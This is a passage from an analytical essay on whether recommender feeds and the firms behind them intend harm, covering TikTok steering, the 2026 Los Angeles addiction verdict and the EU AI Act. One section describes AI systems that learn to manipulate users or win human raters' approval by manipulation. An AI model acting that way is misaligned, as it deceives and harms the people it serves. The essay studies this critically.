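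An investigator has to look inside the company to tell a hidden instruction from a side effect of the objective. They could compare the ranking's weights before and after a suspicious change, or remove the suspect rule and rerun the ranking on the same videos. In the example, removing the instruction puts the camps first, by 16 to 12. If the longer objective is the cause, there is no such rule to remove, and the camps come first only if the company stops counting the rest of the visit.

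Even a full copy of the code might not reveal what a rule is for. Markey cites a Justice Department official's estimate that TikTok's software has two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. The same official argued that no review could show that the features served commercial rather than malicious ends. This is plausible, because TikTok already promotes and demotes videos for business reasons, and a rule that demotes gory videos to please advertisers works the same way as one that demotes videos about the camps to please Beijing.

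Records of who asked for the rule, when and why would show the difference. If engineers introduced a demotion a week after a call from a ministry, and a note cited the call, that would be the same kind of evidence that exists for the Internet Research Agency. The records might instead show that a manager asked for the rule without instructions, just to avoid trouble, in which case the state would have got what it wanted without anyone there asking for it.

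Retraining the algorithm would not necessarily stop a state from steering the feed. Retraining changes the numbers that the software learns from data, so it would leave a separate hand-written filter in place. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the licence might also forbid the venture to remove such filters. And if the new training data comes from the old feed, it will contain few examples of people watching whatever the old feed hid. MacCarthy and Schonander want the venture to publish the terms of the licence and let independent researchers test the feed. These steps would be more informative than the promise to retrain.

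### Borrowed purpose

If China did steer TikTok, the purpose might still belong only to China. John Searle distinguished the *intrinsic* intentionality of a mind from the *derived* intentionality of things people use to mean something, using "intentionality" in Brentano's sense of being about something. A thirsty person is in a state that really is directed at drinking. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way. Someone who calls a lawn thirsty is speaking only *as if* the lawn wanted water. On Searle's view, a computer's states have at best derived intentionality, like the sentence, and often only as-if intentionality, like the lawn.

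In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett replies by imagining someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect her frozen body until then. She can't foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to find its own energy, judge dangers and set itself new tasks. By Searle's reasoning, all the robot's purposes derive from hers. But on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, people are in the robot's position, because natural selection built them to preserve their genes. Dennett concludes that human intentionality is also derived, and that this doesn't make it less real.

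The sleeper has purposes to lend and natural selection has none, so the parallel between them fails. But that difference doesn't show that software can only borrow its purposes. If real purposes came out of a process that had none, perhaps training can produce them too. Searle could still say that intentionality requires at least the possibility of consciousness, which would rule out today's feeds if they are not conscious. That is a separate argument, which doesn't depend on who built the software.

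It is easier to decide whether a steered feed has a *goal* of its own, because the answer depends on how the state steers it. Suppose engineers add a rule that halves the score of any video with "Xinjiang" in its caption. If users start writing "XJ" instead, the rule misses their videos until an official notices and has the new term added. If the missing videos make people more curious about the camps, the rule stays the same. The officials steer the feed, and the rule, like a letter, only carries their latest instruction.

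Suppose engineers regularly ask users what they think of China and train the feed to raise the share of favourable answers. The feed would come to use whatever methods raised that share and drop those that stopped working. It might show cookery videos instead of scenery because they worked better, even though no official had thought of using them. The officials would have chosen the goal, but the feed would be steering towards it. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained TikTok this way.

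In Romania, TikTok's feed could keep promoting whatever drew a response while other people supplied the responses. It did not need a political goal, even one given to it by someone else.

### Whose view does a feed express?

American courts face a related problem, because the First Amendment protects how a platform selects posts for a feed only if the selection expresses something. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts, but a majority held that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to their main feeds, much as newspaper editors do. In a footnote, the majority said it did not address feeds that respond "solely to how users act online".

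Justice Amy Coney Barrett explored this gap in a separate opinion. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she argued, the algorithm only implements their choice, which the Constitution protects. But she asked whether the same is true in two cases where people decide less of what the software does. In one, an algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. In the other, owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out which posts those are.

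Judges have since applied the footnote to TikTok. Zhao's *TikTok After Moody* describes the lawsuits that fourteen states filed in October 2024 over harm to young users. TikTok argued that its recommendations were protected speech, but at least ten attorneys general have defeated its motions to dismiss, though not all on this ground. A New York judge reasoned that the state was objecting to the user's editorial choices, not TikTok's. Judges assume at this stage that the state's allegations are true, so they have not found that TikTok's feed works this way.

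Zhao proposes asking whether a recommender uses features of the videos themselves, such as their subject, or only records of how people responded to them. If it uses only the responses, it conveys no human preference about content. The law professor Jack Balkin disagrees, because people programmed the algorithm to maximise engagement and it furthers their goals. Zhao answers that if "this is relevant to you" counts as a message, even a feed in order of date might express one. Balkin is right that the company has a goal, but it can pursue that goal without expressing a view, just as a shopkeeper can stock whatever sells without telling customers what he thinks of the goods.

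A more practical difficulty is that few feeds of this pure kind may exist. A critic at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, doubted that anyone was proposing the algorithm Barrett described. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* says it is unclear what happens when a feed mostly follows users' tastes but also screens posts against the company's rules. TikTok seems to be such a mixed case. In its ruling on TikTok, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the company promotes and demotes some videos for business and other reasons.

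Zhao's test could also miss covert steering. An engineer could demote every video that is popular with followers of Uyghur activists. This rule would use only records of users' behaviour, but it would still enforce a preference about content, just as a list of banned words would.

A feed that Beijing had altered would express someone's view about China, unlike one that only followed its users. The First Amendment might still not protect that expression, because companies abroad have no rights under it. Barrett asks in her opinion whether it would matter if Americans ran the algorithms at the direction of foreign executives. In the joint venture, American managers direct the feed, but a foreign company owns the underlying algorithm.

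## The 2026 addiction verdict and the EU's ban on manipulative AI

A court can hold a company responsible for what its feed does without deciding whether the feed wants anything, or even whether the company meant any harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. The European Union has banned some kinds of manipulative AI, and what the ban covers depends partly on the word "purposefully".

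### Four kinds of fault

The Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for state criminal law, distinguishes four kinds of fault. A person causes a harm with *purpose* if causing it is her conscious aim. She causes it with *knowledge* if she is practically certain that her conduct will cause it. She is *reckless* if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. She is *negligent* if she fails to notice such a risk when a reasonable person in her place would have.

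Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on what someone was thinking, while negligence depends on how far their conduct fell short of a standard. Civil courts define negligence even more broadly, as a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is therefore the easiest of the four to prove against a company whose staff deny meaning any harm.

### The case against Instagram and YouTube

The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. She said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use had worsened her anxiety, depression and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

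Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what their users publish, which made it hard for her to sue over particular posts. Her lawyers therefore challenged the features that deliver the posts, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. According to WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the jurors were told to ignore the content she saw.

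Much of the evidence concerned time. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg said his goal for 2016 was a 12% increase in the time people spent. MLex quotes slides on the company's priorities for 2017 that listed time spent as a "top line goal" and "under 13s" as a "big bet", although Instagram officially barred children under 13. Staff wrote in 2018 that to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in as "tweens". According to a 2020 document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back.

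Fortune (2026) reports that, in a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been one of the company's major goals until some time in 2017, but denied that it was trying to make its products addictive. In Los Angeles, Kaley's lawyer Mark Lanier showed him a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram that had average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. According to *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026), he replied that milestones were not goals but something the company would expect to see "if we do good work".

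This is the distinction Michael Bratman drew between intending a result and merely expecting it. By his tests, if Instagram's managers would have looked for ways to raise use had it stayed at 40 minutes, the milestone was a goal, whatever they called it. The document does not show whether they would have, but in another one Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described a goal for time spent and not just a forecast. He wrote that short videos had driven time spent to record highs and that his own "stretch goal" was to get on course to overtake TikTok on that measure.

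The documents are therefore good evidence that Meta intended young people to spend more time on its apps, at least for some years. They are weaker evidence that it intended anyone to become addicted, because a company can also increase the time people spend on a product by making one they are glad to have used. WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg made a version of this argument, saying that people who have a bad experience have no reason to keep coming back. That is true of most products but not of addictive ones, as shown by the heroin users who kept working for doses of morphine that they rated as worthless.

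Evidence that Meta had heard warnings bears more directly on fault. Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that Meta allowed filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, although employees and 18 experts had raised concerns that the filters could be harmful. Zuckerberg said that the company had chosen not to recommend the filters, and that removing them would have been "paternalistic". Someone who goes ahead despite a warning may be reckless without wanting the harm.

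The companies also disputed that the apps had caused it. Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Lanier answered that she often watched YouTube without logging in, so the company's records missed some of her use. But Kaley only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, not that the apps were the only or main cause.

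### What the jury found

Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains seven questions, which cover two separate failures. The first two ask whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five concern warnings:

- whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way
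- whether it knew, or should have known, that users would not realise this
- whether it failed to warn them adequately
- whether a reasonable platform would have given a warning or instructions
- whether the failure was a substantial factor in the harm

The jury answered yes to all seven, and yes to the same questions in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

News reports often described these findings as stronger than they were. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that the jury had concluded the apps "were deliberately built to be addictive" and that executives knew it. None of the seven questions contains the word "addictive" or concerns what anyone did deliberately. WPXI reported that the jury found the companies *knew* of the danger, but jurors could also answer yes if they decided the companies should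 have known. No question concerns the recommendation software separately from the rest of the app, so the jurors did not have to decide what the algorithm wanted or what it steered towards.

A third form, Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, came closer to addressing the companies' state of mind. On it, the jury found that K.G.M. had proved by clear and convincing evidence that both companies acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". That standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

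In ordinary English, malice is a wish to hurt someone. California's Civil Code also counts despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety as malice. A company can be severely reckless in this way without wanting to hurt anyone. The question also joins three kinds of misconduct with "or", so the answer doesn't show which of them the jurors found.

The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70% of each sum, or $4.2 million in total, and Google's was $1.8 million. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, and Daily Journal reports votes of ten to two on negligence and harm.

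In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her conclusion that there was substantial evidence of design features "that would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". She was describing the features' effect, not anyone's plan. She was also deciding only whether the jury had enough evidence for its verdict, not whether she agreed with it. On punitive damages, she found substantial evidence that Meta had shown conscious disregard for the safety of its minor users, according to a press release from the plaintiff's side, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). The most serious finding to survive is therefore about Meta ignoring a risk rather than intending harm.

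Meta and YouTube have both appealed the verdict. The Associated Press article *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube filed its notice of appeal in July, less than a week after Meta.

### Settlements in place of findings

In August 2026, a second set of claims against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California. A group of states had accused the company of deliberately designing features that addict children (Los Angeles Times, *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Their exhibits included a 2016 email that described Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent" (The Next Web, *'The young ones are the best ones'*). Meta settled about a week into the trial, the day after Mosseri began testifying and before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

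According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm, and an independent auditor will check what the company does. About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms.

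Meta denied the allegations and admitted no guilt, but The New Republic's *Meta Caves With $17 Billion Settlement in Social Media Addiction Case* describes the lawsuit as about how Meta "intentionally designed" its apps to addict children, as if the settlement had established this. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial is expensive and would expose its executives and documents to public scrutiny.

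The second Los Angeles trial also ended in settlements. It was to test the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. first and with K.D.B. shortly afterwards, on 30 October, during jury selection. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled two days before opening statements were due. A case scheduled for the summer had also ended without a trial. By early November, K.G.M.'s was the only Los Angeles test case to have reached a jury verdict.

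### Is ranking an editorial choice?

The appeals will probably depend on whether a feed's design can be separated from its content. The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Comments on the Jury Verdict* that it can't, because a social media service consists of other people's posts, and choosing how to arrange them is a publisher's editorial decision. If he is right, Section 230 and the First Amendment might protect that decision as they protect the choice of what to print.

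In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations are harmful only because of the content they deliver. He imagines an Instagram that keeps these features but shows only videos of paint drying, and says nobody would become addicted to it.

Masnick is right that the features need content to work on, but this doesn't show that they contribute nothing. A slot machine that never paid out would hook nobody, but the timing of its payouts, which is part of its design, may be what makes it hard to leave. A better experiment would give two similar groups of teenagers the same queue of videos and turn on autoplay for only one group. If only that group struggled to stop, autoplay would be part of the cause.

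That experiment works for autoplay and endless scrolling but not for ranking. Changing the ranking changes which videos people see, so no one can vary it while keeping the content the same. Goldman's argument is therefore much stronger against claims about recommendation than against claims about autoplay. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* also quotes the other view, that Section 230 exists to spare websites the crushing work of policing posts. That purpose matters much less when the complaint is that a company should never have built a certain feature.

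The editorial defence also makes it harder for the companies to describe what their feeds promote as something that just happened. An editor who claims the right to choose what goes on the front page accepts that she chose it, and Meta is in a similar position if its ranking is an exercise of its own judgement.

### Testing as a place for intention

Even if no engineer decided to hook anyone, the company's intention might lie in its routine of testing changes and keeping those that raise engagement. Suppose a video app tries out autoplay. One group of teenagers keeps the old version and watches for an average of 40 minutes a day. In the group with autoplay, 90% of the teenagers still watch for 40 minutes, but the other 10% find it hard to stop and watch for 100. The new average is

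0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46 minutes

The company sees the average time spent rise by 15% and gives autoplay to everyone. Someone who looked only at the average would not know that all the extra time came from one teenager in ten.

On Larry Wright's account, hooking that tenth of users is now part of autoplay's function, because the company kept autoplay for the extra minutes and those minutes came from hooking people. The influence would also meet Pepp and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which does not require an intention. Whether the company *intended* to hook anyone depends on what its managers knew, and the same test result fits all four kinds of fault:

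| What the managers do | Closest kind of fault |
|---|---|
| They look only at the average, and the risk occurs to no one | Negligence, if a reasonable company would have checked |
| A researcher warns that some users may be unable to stop, and they launch anyway without checking | Recklessness |
| They see where the extra minutes come from and launch anyway | Knowledge |
| They choose the next feature because it will hook more people | Purpose |

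The third row is less clear than it looks, because managers who launch autoplay *for* the extra minutes, knowing that every extra minute comes from people who can't stop, may also intend to hook them. If hooking people is how autoplay produces the extra minutes, and the managers know this and keep autoplay for those minutes, then hooking is their means and they intend it. They might say that hooking was only a side effect, but the pilot who bombs civilians to break morale could equally say that he would be glad if morale collapsed without any deaths, and the deaths are still his means.

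The first row involves no such plan. The testing routine does for watch time much of what Bratman thought an intention does. It tracks watch time, discards changes that lower it and prompts staff to look for new changes. Since executives also set watch time as a goal, it is fair to say the company intends to raise it. It doesn't follow that the company intends every means its tests happen to find. If a sales director tells her staff to double sales and never asks how, she hasn't intended the lies one of them tells, though she may well be to blame for them.

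List and Pettit hold that a group can have attitudes its members lack, but they also require an agent to represent what it aims at. A company whose records contain only average viewing times represents longer viewing but not teenagers getting hooked, so on their account it does not aim to hook them. It is less clear whether the company has that aim if one of its files breaks the figures down by user but no one with authority has read it. California law sets a stricter test for punitive damages against a corporation. The plaintiff must connect the misconduct to an officer, a director or a managing agent, so the testing routine alone would not be enough.

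The public evidence about Meta fits the second row best. Its executives wanted teenagers to spend more time on its platforms, watched the figures and heard warnings. That is consistent with a conscious disregard of risk, which is what Kuhl let stand.

### "Purposefully" in the EU's AI Act

European legislators tried to write a rule against manipulation by AI without waiting for a particular harm. Article 5 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lists prohibited practices. The bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

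The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if three more conditions hold. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must thereby cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The result must be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

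In the EU's ban, "purposefully" describes the technique, while "the objective, or the effect" describes what the technique does to people's behaviour. The two phrases are therefore compatible, although the first seems to require an intent to manipulate and the second seems to require only a distorting effect. A shopping app might use a false countdown clock on purpose, to hurry customers along, without aiming to push anyone into ruinous debt. If the clock has that effect, the company can't defend itself by saying it only wanted quicker sales.

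The drafting history supports a broad reading of the ban. The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, which would have required an aim. The final text replaced those words with "the objective, or the effect", and a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) adds that the provider need not have intended to cause significant harm.

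It remains unclear *whose* purpose "purposefully" refers to. If it must be a person's, the first ban would not cover a recommender that learned to manipulate without anyone's knowledge. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which discusses an earlier draft with the same word, proposes looking for the purpose in the system's behaviour. It adapts three tests from Carroll and colleagues. A system has an *incentive* if influencing people increases its reward in training. It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. It is *covert* to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.

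By these tests, the planner from the earlier example manipulates purposefully when it shows a calm user an outrage clip. It gains by hooking the user, who probably doesn't know why the clip appeared. The greedy recommender that hooks a user through a random experiment isn't manipulating purposefully, because it has no incentive to change anyone. Franklin and colleagues introduce the notion of intent to exclude influence that happens by chance.

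To make "planning" measurable, Franklin and colleagues borrow Ashton's requirement that the system predict the outcome. But a Q-learning planner may never forecast that clips will hook anyone, so a company could stay within the law by training its recommender in a way that produces no forecasts to inspect. They also warn against relying too much on covertness, since people can often see that someone is using guilt to manipulate them and give in anyway. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, similarly argues that telling chatbot users they are talking to a machine does not stop them from becoming attached to it, and some evidence suggests that such labels increase their trust.

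The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do not bind courts, but they avoid the difficulty about forecasts. Under the guidelines, the phrase covers techniques that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or that objectively aim to. A system can therefore fall under the ban even if neither its provider nor the business using it intended any manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that pick up manipulative techniques from training data, or that learn to win human raters' approval by manipulating them. Williams and colleagues found something close to this when they trained chatbots on simulated users' feedback.

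Wright's account probably gives the most sensible interpretation of "objectively aim", a strange phrase for an effect nobody intended. A technique objectively aims at manipulation if the system uses it because it manipulates, whether training, a company's tests or a person selected it for that effect. The planner's clip qualifies, and so does autoplay in the example above if autoplay counts as part of an AI system. A random recommendation that happens to hook someone doesn't qualify, because it wasn't selected for that effect.

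The second ban in Article 5, which doesn't include the word "purposefully", may matter more for a case like Kaley's. It forbids AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again with the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour and causing significant harm. One example in the guidelines is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. But under the guidelines, personalised recommendations count as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and respects users' preferences and controls.

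Both bans also require a distorted decision and a significant harm, which are hard to show for a feed. Deciding to watch one more video is hardly harmful, though ten thousand such decisions may be. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up but doubts that it will prevent much of it in practice, because each conversation or recommendation looks insignificant. Franklin and colleagues would have extended the Act to cover people's preferences. A system that changes what someone likes today might alter their behaviour only much later, when it would be hard to connect the two.

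### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose giving up the search for the machine's purpose. In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), they start from the premise that AI programs have no intentions, at least for now, which leaves a gap wherever the law depends on a state of mind. For example, an American politician who sues for libel must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to her, then on this premise the chatbot has no state of mind that could meet that test.

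They propose applying objective standards to AI and holding the people and companies behind it responsible for meeting them. The law could require reasonable care in designing and using the software, or it could treat the software as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. They compare the company to an employer, who is responsible for what an employee does at work. A company that replaces a worker with a program should not owe the public less care than before.

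The Los Angeles verdict shows that jurors can decide what a reasonable platform would have done without first settling a question in the philosophy of mind. This approach also avoids giving companies a reason to build software whose workings nobody can describe as planning, which a stricter test of intention would do.

The objective standard has two weaknesses. When every platform uses endless feeds and autoplay, jurors have few examples of what a reasonable one would do instead. More seriously, a court can identify the harm and still choose the wrong remedy, because whether a remedy lasts depends partly on what the system steers towards. If a judge orders an app to remove autoplay, but the company still tests every change by watch time, it will tend to find another feature with the same effect. Hiding the number of "likes" on minors' posts, as Meta's settlement requires, blocks only one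 way of increasing use. The two-hour limit should be harder to get around because it caps the time spent, whatever features the app uses. Ayres and Balkin could reply that we can ask what a system steers towards without attributing intentions to it. They would be right, but this makes their premise less important to their proposal than their paper's title suggests.

### How people judge chairmen and robots

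Jurors and legislators also bring ordinary ideas about intention with them, and those ideas depend on morality more than one might expect. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment in which 78 people in a Manhattan park each read one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

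The other version had "help" in place of "harm". The chairman was just as indifferent, and the environment benefited. Only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people in many countries, found the same pattern.

Researchers disagree about why. Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of how people understand acting intentionally. Some think that people are answering a question about blame instead, and others think that ignoring a reason against doing something reveals more about a person than ignoring a reason in favour. On any of these explanations, if an executive wants only watch time but knows that it harms children, most people will say that he harmed them intentionally. If the same feed had happened to teach millions of children Spanish, few would say that he had taught them intentionally.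 This may be one reason reporters wrote that the jury had found the apps deliberately addictive. It does not show that the jurors made a mistake, because the court did not ask them whether the harm was intentional.

People also attribute guilty states of mind to machines. In "Guilty Artificial Minds" (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer told 513 participants about an agent that knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. Depending on the participant, the agent was a human, a company or a robot run by AI. The participants rated how wrong the action was, how much the agent deserved blame, whether it knew of the risk and whether it wanted the harm. The ratings were fairly similar for all three agents.

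Stuart and Kneer tested whether people meant this only loosely, as when someone says that a car doesn't want to start. They let participants say that the robot "knew" only in a figurative sense, and participants were generally unwilling to do so. This is some evidence that they meant it literally, but the story had already presented the robot as running the risk knowingly, which may have encouraged them to take its knowledge for granted. Participants also blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there is a victim, people may worry about letting the responsible humans off.

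Other studies suggest the worry is justified. In "Playing the Blame Game with Robots" (2021), Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. The more capable it seemed, the more willing participants were to call it reckless, and the more blame they shifted from the human user to the machine. In a 2024 study by Kneer and Markus Christen, participants in the United States, Germany and Japan considered an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. They were willing to hold the weapon itself responsible, and partly excused the humans involved.

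None of these experiments was about a recommender, and people may judge a feed differently from a robot because it has no body and never visibly does anything. If they judge both the same way, a company accused of harming its users would benefit from people seeing its feed as a clever agent that makes its own decisions. Kaley's lawyers had good reason to describe Instagram to the jury as a badly designed product.
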